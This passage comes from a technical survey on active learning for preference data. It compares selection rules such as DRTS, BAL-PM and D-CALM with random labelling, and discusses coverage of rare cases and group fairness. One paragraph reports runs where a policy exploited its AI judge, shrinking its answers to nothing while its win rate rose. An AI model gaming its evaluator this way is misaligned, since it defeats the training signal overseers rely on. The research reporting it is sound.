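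Small probabilities increase the variance of weighted estimates, however, and Beygelzimer and colleagues name controlling the variance as the main difficulty. Suppose the 500 rare cases in the pool above had a π of 0.002 instead of 0.5. The developer would expect to label one of them, with a weight of 500, and would have a 37% chance of labeling none. With one such label and 950 labels of weight 10, the sample would be about as informative for an overall average as 290 equally weighted labels.

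Their rule for choosing p limits this problem. It keeps the classifiers whose weighted loss is close to the lowest and sets p to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the new item. The method therefore mainly labels items that help choose between the remaining classifiers. In their experiments, it needed substantially fewer labels than random selection without losing accuracy.

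Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapt the weights to a fixed pool, where a labelled item cannot be drawn again. Simply dividing by the probability of each draw does not work in this setting, because later draws cannot include the items already labelled. If q is the probability of the m-th draw from a pool of N items and the total budget is M, the corrected weight is

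1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

With a pool of 10,000 items and a budget of 1,000, the first item drawn has a weight of 1 under random selection. Its weight is 0.55 if the selection rule made it twice as likely as average to be drawn, and 1.90 if the rule made it half as likely. When the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1.

Correcting the bias did not always produce better models. In linear regression, where each data point affects the whole fitted line, the weights gave better estimates from fewer labels. In neural networks with far more parameters than data, Farquhar and colleagues found that correction could be useless or harmful, because the original bias helped the networks generalise. They explain that a data point in such a network mostly affects predictions for similar inputs, so extra labels in one region need not distort predictions in other regions.

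A reward model could resemble either case. Weights are more likely to help when the reward model is a small scoring layer on a frozen language model, because that is closer to linear regression. In a large network that the developer retrains in full, down-weighting the extra labels on a rare case could waste them. A correctly specified model needs no weights, as explained in the previous section. None of these experiments used preference comparisons, so whether weights would help a given reward model has to be tested directly.

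### Why weights cannot repair top-score selection

A rule that selects the highest-scoring comparisons gives every candidate comparison an inclusion probability of either 1 or 0, given the current model. Inverse-probability weighting then changes nothing, because every selected comparison has a weight of 1. The unselected comparisons would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and they have no labels to weight.

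Farquhar and colleagues calculate that if a rule ignores a set of items, the weighted estimate of the average loss is too low by the total loss on those items divided by the pool size. Suppose the 500 rare cases have no chance of selection. The true error rate is 11.5%, but the weighted estimate averages 9.5% because it in effect counts the rare cases as free of errors. The coverage formula gave 10% because it averaged over the covered cases alone. A model trained on the weighted loss likewise incurs no penalty for mistakes on cases the rule ignored.

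The starting set is usually random, so every comparison has some chance of selection before the process begins. But to calculate a comparison's overall chance, the developer would have to know what the rule would have selected after every other starting set, which depends on labels that nobody collected. And if one run misses a group, the developer has no labels for that group from that run, even if other runs would have found it.

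A zero probability can be harmless in one situation. Under the rule of Beygelzimer and colleagues, p is zero when, whatever label an item has, all the remaining classifiers would have the same loss on it. Skipping the item leaves their ranking unchanged, as did the filled-in labels in the earlier method by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. Skipping is safe because, with high probability, the best classifier is still among those remaining. A top-score rule with a fixed budget offers no such assurance, because it also skips items on which plausible models disagree when other items score higher.

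Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the weights usable by turning scores into probabilities or making a fraction of the picks at random. If 10% of 1,000 picks were random, the 500 rare cases would get about five labels, each with a weight of about 100. The overall estimate would become unbiased, but the estimated accuracy on rare cases would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. It is therefore much easier to give a group some chance of selection than to learn how well the model performs on it.

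### Why a large labelled set can still mislead

Extra labels do little to reduce the error from a selective sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the difference between a sample mean and the mean of the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. The formula requires no assumptions about how the sample arose, because it only rewrites the difference between the two means.

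Suppose a developer labels 20,000 comparisons from a pool of 200,000 to estimate how often people prefer the shorter response, and that people prefer it about half the time. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 44. Labeling 40,000 comparisons with the same ρ reduces the error only to 5 points, the typical error of a random sample of 100.

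Meng applied the formula to polling for the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

Selection rules can produce far larger correlations because they choose comparisons for their difficulty. Suppose uncertainty sampling picks a tenth of the pool, and the current model is right on 60% of those comparisons and 92% of the rest. Its accuracy on the selected comparisons is 28.8 points below its true average of 88.8%, and ρ is −0.30. The 20,000 selected labels then estimate average accuracy about as well as a single randomly chosen label would. They may still be excellent training data, because the formula covers only the error of an average.

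The correlation ρ also varies by question. The same labelled set could give an accurate figure for how often people prefer shorter responses and a very inaccurate one for how often they want a reply that draws on their faith. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everything in it was selected. To estimate it, a developer would also need labels for some of the comparisons the rule did not select.

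## Selected and random comparison sets compared

Researchers who have trained the same model on selected and on random comparisons disagree about whether selection helps, partly because they tested different selection rules and trained their models differently. Most report only average performance. A few also recorded which responses each rule picked, and these records show what the selected sets lack.

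### Thirty responses to every prompt

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Thirty language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt, and each rule selected one pair of responses per prompt. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The researchers trained a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on each dataset, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

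The table shows gains over that starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The policy gain is the average across four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The reward-model gain is measured on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average score for the preferred response and the average gap between that score and the rejected response's score.

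| Rule | Policy gain | Reward-model gain | Preferred response | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 0.18 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.59 |
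| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 1.63 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both measures, while DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse on both. InfoMax produced a worse policy than random selection did, and a reward model of about the same quality.

DeltaQwen is a fixed rule that always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and counts the larger model's response as preferred without using a judge. It produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to the lack of variety in DeltaQwen's pairs. Someone choosing a dataset by policy benchmarks alone would have picked the least varied one.

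How many labels selection saves also depends on what the developer is training. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models, however, needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full, unselected dataset, a saving of only a third.

### What each set lacks

Thirty models can form 435 pairings, so random selection compared each pairing about 140 times. The random set therefore contains every combination of strong and weak responses, but few examples of each.

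InfoMax selects for uncertain outcomes, and it mostly picked responses from smaller and older models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the large recent models scored so consistently well that the ensemble's uncertainty about them was low, whereas the small models sometimes did well and often failed. The preferred responses in the InfoMax set scored 3.67 on average, below the average for all responses in the random set (4.04). The InfoMax set therefore has few comparisons between two good answers.

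DTS, by contrast, searches for the best response, so it mostly paired strong answers from large models, with an average lead of only 0.27 points. This set should contain many subtle distinctions, but it gives a reward model few examples of bad answers to learn from. The accuracy of those distinctions also depends on the judge, which agreed with people 62.7% of the time in a check on AlpacaEval data.

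DRTS pairs the response likely to be best with the one likely to be worst, so its comparison set has few close pairs. The paired responses also tend to differ in many ways at once, and the label does not show which difference mattered.

These gaps can affect a rare case even though every prompt gets a label. Suppose that the 30 models reply to a user who believes that a newsreader is sending them private signals. Five offer to decode the signals, 24 take the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and one produces gibberish. A random pair has a 28% chance of containing one offer to decode and one careful reply. If the reward model wrongly scores the offers to decode highest, DTS would probably compare two of those offers with each other, and DRTS would probably compare one of them with the gibberish. The judge would rightly prefer the offer to the gibberish, but that label would reinforce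 the reward model's mistake.

The responses in the pool mattered as much as the selection rule. DRTS gave a policy gain of 0.017 when the pool held only the 15 largest models' responses, compared with 0.046 for random selection from the full pool. The gain from DRTS rose to 0.073 with only the 15 smallest models' responses, and to 0.090 with responses from the five largest and five smallest models. DRTS depends on having weak responses in the pool, which a developer who samples only from its latest model may not have.

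### How stable the differences are

The advantage of selected sets over random ones for reward models is uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from their single run of random selection. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning. The researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each adaptive rule and kept the one with the best score on RewardBench 2, while random selection has no settings to tune. The standard deviation between DRTS seeds was 0.025, so the best of 12 equally good combinations would beat their average by about 0.04 by luck. That would account for the higher DRTS figure but not for all of DeltaUCB's.

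Results on other prompts are also mixed. The table shows reward-model gains for four prompt collections:

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| DTS | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.348 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.383 |

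DTS never beat random selection. InfoMax was slightly better than random on three collections and clearly worse on Tulu 3, the largest. DeltaUCB was the only rule in the table that beat random selection on all four collections.

The advantage for policies is better supported, since DRTS still gained 0.114 in the five-seed test. However, about half of its lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the average gains in the original run were 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random selection.

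The lead also shrank when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other methods for training a policy directly on comparisons:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |

DRTS beat random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The lead with SimPO equalled the standard deviation between training runs. Some of the advantage of wide gaps may therefore come from DPO, which Pang and colleagues found can handle close pairs badly. The same random comparisons improved a policy more than three times as much with SimPO as with DPO. With InfoMax and IPO, the policy's mathematics score fell from 76% to almost zero.

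### Selecting prompts as well as responses

Melikidze and colleagues gave every prompt a label, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule that can leave prompts out. In each round, a policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a judge labels some pairs of responses, and DPO updates the policy. The rule keeps the prompts where the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy. Random selection uses the same number of labels.

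The researchers trained policies with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Random selection produced the higher average win rate against the starting policy in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, random selection gave a win rate of 54.7%, while the active rule gave 49.0%, no better than leaving the policy untrained.

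The active rule did prevent some failures. In certain runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge and lost its general abilities. One Gemma-2B policy wrote shorter and shorter answers until it produced nothing, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection.

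The active rule had the higher win rate in ten combinations, including the six where random selection had led to a collapse. In the other four, its lead was two percentage points or less. But each result averages only three runs, and the spread between runs suggests that a single bad run often caused the drop. For example, Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, which is roughly what three runs would give if one lost about 29 points and the others lost nothing. Six collapses under random selection against three under active selection is therefore weak evidence that active selection is safer.

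Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The researchers conclude that the gains do not justify the extra computing time. This is convincing when an AI judge provides labels for less than a cent, but the extra time matters much less when people provide them. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the additional 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, so the rule would pay for itself by saving one human label per cycle. It usually saved none, which is a stronger objection than the computing time.

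The experiment tests only this one active rule, so it provides little evidence about D-optimal design or BALD. The researchers also didn't report which prompts the rule left out, but its first step suggests that consistent mistakes are less likely to get a label than occasional ones. If a policy offers to decode the newsreader's signals every time, in much the same words, its responses have low entropy, and the rule will tend to drop the prompt.

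### Comparisons labelled by people

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested uncertainty sampling and two selection rules that used an ensemble of reward models. Over five runs, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random selection. The experiment started with 92,858 comparisons in which people had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, Gleave and Irving drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that the selection rule scored highest, until they had 4,096 labels.

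Gleave and Irving suggest that uncertainty sampling favoured comparisons on which people's answers were noisy. Ensembles should have avoided this problem, so they tested the ensembles against a simulated judge whose exact answer probabilities they knew. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. All the members came from one pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspect they were too similar for their disagreement to reveal their errors.

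The design also shows that average accuracy is a poor measure of coverage. The rule could pick a comparison from the lower-scoring half of the pool only if all 16 candidates came from that half, which happens once in 65,536 draws. A set of 4,096 selected labels would probably contain none from that half, while a random set would contain about 2,048. Comparisons can move between the halves as the model learns, but at any given moment the rule almost never selected from the lower half, and accuracy was still about the same as with random selection.

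Informative queries may also fail to help because their answers are irrelevant to the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on movement and object-handling tasks. In a simple navigation task, queries selected by ensemble disagreement often covered movements that the agent no longer made. The agent learned faster when the queries covered its recent behaviour instead. In walking and running tasks, performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history. These results are a good reason to concentrate labels on the policy's current behaviour, but doing so leaves fewer labels for situations that the policy seldom meets.

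The best recent evidence for selection comes from Zhao and Jun, whose greedy rule favours comparisons whose winner is still in doubt. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, keeping the language model Gemma 2 frozen and training only a linear scoring layer. Each rule selected comparisons to label in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, training on the greedy rule's selections consistently predicted held-out human choices better than training on random selections or those of four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

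Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices. They measured how much each rule gained over picking a response at random. If a baseline rule gains 1 point and the greedy rule gains 1.1, for example, the relative improvement is 10%. The greedy rule was ahead of all five baselines at all three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

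Better uncertainty estimates are one plausible reason Zhao and Jun's result differs from Gleave and Irving's. Zhao and Jun used a linear layer on frozen features, so they could calculate uncertainty from a formula, while Gleave and Irving had to infer it from similar networks. However, because the features were frozen, the experiment cannot show which set better covers distinctions that Gemma 2 does not represent. Zhao and Jun also do not report how many helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons each rule selected, and a shift in that mix could improve accuracy on one kind while reducing it on the other.

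### Training a different model on the selected data

Developers often keep labels after replacing the model used to select them. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites Settles's warning that a selected dataset is tied to the type of model used to select it and may be less useful for the next model.

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared selected training data with random data on four text classification datasets, using three types of model. Selected data beat random data in 60.9% of cases when the same type of model selected the data and learned from it, but in only 37.5% when one type selected the data and another learned from it. On movie reviews, for instance, a recurrent neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random data, 67.0% with data it had selected, and 65.1% with data selected by a support vector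 machine.

Selection worked better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where the selected data usually remained useful to a different model. In text classification, at least one selection rule beat random data in 75% of cases, but the rule that did so varied. Lowell and colleagues point out that a developer would need a large random sample to check whether a rule is working, and paying for that sample would defeat the purpose of selection.

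These models predate the pretrained networks that developers now use. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) finds that data selected with one pretrained language model generally works reasonably well for training another, although on most datasets it fails for some pairs of models. How much two models differed in the data they selected depended more on the selection rule than on which models were paired.

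Melikidze and colleagues' results already include such a transfer, because their selecting model used features from a 4-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen, while the models they trained afterwards came from the Llama family. The gains from DRTS held despite the change of model. But the selecting model had learned its features from earlier preference data, so the experiment does not show how well the rules work when a developer has no good reward model.

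### Adaptive sampling in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena spreads its votes adaptively without abandoning any pair of models. On this public leaderboard, users type their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the platform chooses the two models. At first, it concentrated votes on models with similar performance, because those results were the least certain. They then developed a rule that samples each pair in proportion to

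√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is its estimated variance. This is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000. A neglected pair thus becomes more likely to get votes, the reverse of what happened in Dasgupta's four-group example.

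Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was selected, so the scores estimate the ranking that equal sampling of all pairs would produce. This weighting partly answers Gölz and colleagues' concern about the platform's uneven sampling.

The rule balances pairs of models but not prompts, which depend on who uses the site. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes on about 50 models, or roughly 200 per pair. English made up 77% of conversations, Chinese 5%, and other languages, such as German and Japanese, less than 2% each. An average pair therefore had fewer than four votes in German. Even a large difference between two models in German will hardly affect the overall ranking, however well the platform spreads votes across models.

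Votes against unrelated models are a poor substitute for direct votes between closely related ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulates a laboratory that wants to know how often a new version of a model beats the old one. With 3,000 votes against unrelated models, the standard Bradley-Terry estimate was typically wrong by 2.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from a bias that more votes would not remove. With 3,000 direct votes between the two versions, the typical error was 0.9 points. The simulation uses a statistical model fitted to Arena votes, in which people tell related models apart more consistently than the overall scores predict. If the same is true of similar responses, a set with few close comparisons, like DRTS's, could leave a reward model with a lasting error on small differences.

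Adaptive sampling is most useful when the question is narrow. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) aimed to identify the single best model. It drew 90% of its comparisons from pairs that included a possible winner and the other 10% at random from all pairs. This raised how often it could certify the best model from 38% to 52%. Pairs in which neither model could be the best would get votes only from the random 10%.

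### Measuring the effect on particular groups

An audit by group needs a way to measure whether a model treats one group's cases differently. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, offer a measure for classification that they call uncertainty bias:

1 − (share of the group's cases with confident predictions) / (share of all other cases with confident predictions)

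A prediction counts as confident if its certainty is at or above the median for the pool. If 30% of the predictions for a group are confident, compared with 60% for everyone else, the uncertainty bias is 0.5. The bias is zero when the two shares are equal and negative when the group's share is higher.

Phillips and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling on records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, using a model that predicted who would be arrested again within two years. They trained the model on 400 random cases, then used uncertainty sampling to add 2,000 more. The difference in the model's certainty between white and Hispanic people mostly disappeared, but the model remained much less certain about Black people, although they were the largest group. In 150 further runs, each with a different starting set, a group that started with a higher uncertainty bias tended to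 have a higher one after 1,500 selected labels.

Uncertainty sampling favours groups with uncertain predictions, so the remaining gap may reflect outcomes that the recorded features cannot predict. It does not prove that Black people's cases got too few labels.

The measure can also miss a neglected group. Phillips and colleagues first tried it on four artificial clusters of points, two of which were absent from the starting set. The absent clusters happened to lie along the model's decision boundary, so their uncertainty bias was high and uncertainty sampling soon found them. But in the hate speech test by Silcock and Löwe, the classifier was confidently wrong about the omitted groups. A reward model that was confident about 80% of comparisons involving psychosis and 60% of others would have an uncertainty bias of −0.33. That looks reassuring, but the model could still get half of the psychosis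 comparisons wrong. An audit therefore has to measure accuracy for each group as well as confidence.

None of the preference-data studies above reports results by human group, so they cannot show whether selection loses distinctions that matter to a minority. Melikidze and colleagues and *Random Is Hard to Beat* used AI judges, and Zhao and Jun used human labels. Dual active learning on PRISM drew on groups of annotators, but its published scores are averages over all users.

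Averages are equally uninformative about rare distinctions. Suppose selection reduces accuracy from 90% to 50% on a distinction that makes up 1% of a benchmark. The overall score falls by 0.004, one-fifth of the smallest difference between reward models that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. About 34 test comparisons that depend on the distinction would be enough to measure the fall with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A random test set would need about 3,400 comparisons to include that many, or 340,000 if the distinction occurred in 0.01% of cases, so an auditor would have to collect the relevant comparisons deliberately.

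## Selecting comparisons without losing coverage

A developer can keep a selection rule and still protect comparisons it would neglect. Some fixes reserve part of the budget, and others change how the rule scores or groups the pool. The comparisons a fix can recover depend on whether it relies on chance, the model's features, a list of groups, or labels that record what those groups want.

### A reserved random share

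The simplest fix is to choose some of the comparisons at random from the whole pool. Suppose a developer can label 10,000 comparisons from a pool of 200,000 and chooses 10% of them at random. Every comparison in the pool then has at least a 0.5% chance of being labeled, whatever its informativeness score. If a distinction occurs in 0.1% of the pool, the 1,000 random comparisons have a 63% chance of including at least one example of it.

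The pool holds about 200 comparisons with the 0.1% distinction. A developer who recognises the distinction in even one labelled example can search for the others by keyword or similarity and send those for labelling too.

The loss from choosing some comparisons at random depends on how much more useful selected labels are than random ones. If selection reaches the same result with 33% fewer labels, a random label is about two-thirds as useful as a selected one. Replacing 1,000 selected labels with random ones in a budget of 10,000 then loses the equivalent of about 330 selected labels, or 3.3% of the budget. If the selection rule is no better than random selection, as in several of the experiments in the previous section, there is no loss.

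### Rewarding unfamiliar prompts

A developer can also add a bonus to the rule's score for prompts unlike those already selected. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, propose a rule of this kind called BAL-PM. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

U + βH

U is the BALD score, which measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the winner. H is the estimated entropy of the selected prompts if this prompt were added. Entropy here measures how widely the prompts are spread across the language model's embedding space. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

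A prompt's bonus is larger if it lies far from its neighbours in the pool, and it shrinks as BAL-PM selects prompts nearby. BAL-PM updates the bonus after every pick, so it can spread a batch across the pool without retraining the ensemble. The bonus can also lead BAL-PM to select a comparison that the ensemble confidently gets wrong. If every member of the ensemble favours the offer to decode a newsreader's secret signals, U is close to zero, but BAL-PM may still select the comparison because few other prompts in the pool resemble this one.

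Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out human choices equally well. It needed 68% fewer to predict choices between news summaries, which were not in the pool. Plain BALD was no better than random selection on the Reddit data. BAL-PM's savings on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers took the features from much larger language models.

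Much of the gain probably came from avoiding repeated prompts. The Reddit pool had about 14,000 distinct prompts for more than 90,000 comparisons. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, while BAL-PM's batches had no repeats for most of training. In a pool with one comparison per prompt, the bonus would have fewer duplicates to remove, so the gain might be smaller.

The bonus depends only on the prompt, so two comparisons with the same prompt get the same bonus, even if one pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and the other pairs two equivalent answers. It also does not help capture minority preferences about common requests. It favors rare prompts only if their embeddings are far from those of ordinary prompts, and Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may get high scores too. They measured success by the average fit to human choices, so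 their experiments do not show whether the fit improved for rare distinctions.

### Sending labels where the errors are

An unfamiliar prompt may be one that the model already handles well. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, instead send labels to the parts of the pool where a text classifier makes the most mistakes. Their method divides the pool into ten clusters of similar texts and sorts a separate, already labelled development set into the same clusters. If the classifier's accuracy on the development examples in cluster i is Aᵢ, the cluster's share of the next batch is

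(1 − Aᵢ) / (sum of 1 − A over all clusters)

Suppose accuracy is 90% in nine clusters and 50% in the tenth. Out of 50 new labels, the tenth cluster gets about 18 and each of the others gets three or four. The formula does not include cluster size, so a small cluster with many errors can get many labels. Because the shares depend on actual errors, a cluster that the classifier gets confidently wrong will also get labels. The method then splits each cluster into one subcluster per allotted label and picks the most uncertain text in each.

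Hassan and Alikhani compared the method with three alternatives on eight classification datasets, at five budgets from 100 to 300 labels. The table shows how often D-CALM had the higher F1 score, averaged over classes:

| Alternative | Wins with BERT, out of 40 | Wins by more than 5 points with BERT | Wins with a support vector machine, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 33 | 15 | 26 |
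| Most uncertain texts in the whole pool | 32 | 12 | 30 |
| Most uncertain texts in each of ten fixed clusters | 28 | 11 | 34 |

The 40 results are less independent than they look, because the five budgets on each dataset are successive stages of the same runs. The researchers also looked at which examples the rules selected from a dataset of hate speech against different groups. After one round, uncertainty sampling had collected an average of more than 25 examples aimed at Jews and fewer than five aimed at people of colour. D-CALM doubled the number for people of colour. It also found twice as many examples aimed at disabled people as random selection did, and the classifier made fewer errors on both groups.

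The main omission in the comparison with random selection is the labelling of the development set, which contained between 500 and 2,400 examples, more than the largest training budget. Like a random starting set, a development set can miss rare cases.

When people disagree about preference comparisons in a cluster, D-CALM would treat the disagreement as error and keep requesting labels there, much as entropy sampling does. A developer could waste fewer labels by asking several people about a few comparisons in each cluster and measuring how far accuracy falls below the best achievable level.

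### Quotas and the experience of adaptive testing

If the developer knows which topics or groups matter, a quota can guarantee labels for them. *Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets* (Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot, 2022) sets quotas for image classes based on the labels collected so far. If four classes have 120, 60, 15 and 5 labels, the average is 50. The next round allots up to 35 labels to the third class and 45 to the fourth, to bring them up to the average, and none to the other two. The method fills these quotas with images that the current model assigns to each class. If it runs out of such images, it chooses the rest of the batch by random or margin sampling. It outperformed four alternatives, including random selection, on three image datasets.

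These quotas depend on the model's own guesses. If the model confidently assigns an image from a rare class to a common one, the image is not considered for the rare class's quota. A quota for mental health prompts would fail in the same way if a topic classifier filed the message about the newsreader under "television".

Designers of computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Han and Huh's *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* describes one standard criterion, which is to pick the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of the person's ability. This criterion tends to select the same few questions for many people and leave the rest of the question bank unused. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea's *Maximum information stratification method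 for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* points out that the test's owners have then paid to develop questions that nobody sees, and that test takers can tell others about the questions that appear often.

Adaptive tests added two kinds of constraint to the information criterion. Content balancing reserves places for each subject area, so a mathematics test cannot consist entirely of algebra even if algebra questions are the most informative. Exposure control limits how often each question appears. Paper tests had not needed a formula for this. Stocking and Lewis (1995) explain in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* that rules about reusing test forms and retaking the test had controlled in advance how often people saw each question.

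The Sympson-Hetter method, introduced in 1985, caps the share of test takers who see any one question. If the cap is 20% and the formula would pick a certain question for 80% of test takers, the system accepts that pick only a quarter of the time and otherwise moves on to another question. But a cap does not ensure that neglected questions get used, because the next choice may be another popular one. Revuelta and Ponsoda's progressive method, which Barrada and colleagues list among the remedies for underuse, starts with mostly random choices and gives information more weight as the test proceeds.

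*Gradual Maximum Information Ratio Approach to Item Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2009) notes that choosing the best question often conflicts with controlling exposure. But these constraints can bring nearly the whole bank into use. In *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, a method that combines progressive selection with a cap did so with both small and large banks.

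Content balancing has the closest parallel in preference data. A cap on the share of labels that go to one topic, cluster or pair of source models would be more useful than a cap on individual comparisons. The latter would achieve little because a developer usually needs only one or a few labels for each comparison, whereas a test may use one question thousands of times. The progressive method also suits reward models, because their early scores are based on few labels and are the least reliable. A developer could choose most comparisons in the first batches at random, then gradually use the selection rule for more of them.

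Test designers have an advantage because experts write each question to cover a known subject. The prompts in a candidate pool follow no such plan, so someone has to choose categories and sort the prompts into them before a quota can work.

### Labels for the worst-served group

A fixed quota can keep giving labels to a group after the model has learned what it needs about that group. An alternative is to measure the model's performance on each group and favour the one where it is currently worst. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, describe a rule of this kind by Abernethy and colleagues. With probability p, the rule draws a random example from the worst-served group, and otherwise it draws a random example from the whole pool. If p is 50% and the worst-served group makes up 5% of the pool, that group gets 52.5% of the new labels until another group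 falls behind it.

The random draws give every example a chance of being selected, and the rule does not depend on the model's confidence. But it requires knowing which group each example in the pool belongs to and having enough test labels to rank the groups. With 100 test comparisons per group and accuracy near 80%, each group's estimated accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points, so the rule may often pick the wrong group when the true differences are small.

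A more serious problem arises when the labels are biased. Suppose a model predicts who is qualified for a job. A third of men and a third of women are qualified, but the records list only a tenth of women as qualified. If the model rejects every woman, its accuracy for women is 90% according to the records but actually 67%. If its accuracy for men is 80%, men appear to be the worse-served group, so the rule requests more labels for men.

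Li and colleagues showed this effect in two experiments. The first used US census records, in which about a third of men but only a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. The researchers simulated a fairer target by changing the labels of randomly chosen women until the two rates matched. They then trained models on the original labels with a method that balances uncertainty against expected improvements in fairness. Judged by the original labels, the model was more accurate for women and the gap between the sexes narrowed as labels accumulated, but judged by the simulated target, it was less accurate for women and the gap widened.

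The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each judged for offensive language by about ten people. For every tweet, the researchers kept the answer of the labeller most biased against African American English. With uncertainty sampling, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against these labels but grew when measured against more careful ones.

Both experiments exaggerate the problem by design, since one simulated the true target and the other kept only the most biased answers. Across the two experiments, all five selection strategies, including random selection, produced similar patterns. The problem therefore came from the labels, and choosing different examples to label would not have removed it.

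The same could happen with preference comparisons when outsiders answer for a group. Suppose a community prefers blunt replies, but annotators from elsewhere choose the warm reply to its prompts 95% of the time. A reward model that always favours warmth would seem to serve this community well, so a worst-group rule would direct labelling to other groups. A developer needs some answers from each group's own members before trusting the ranking of groups.

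### Fair representation from incomplete votes

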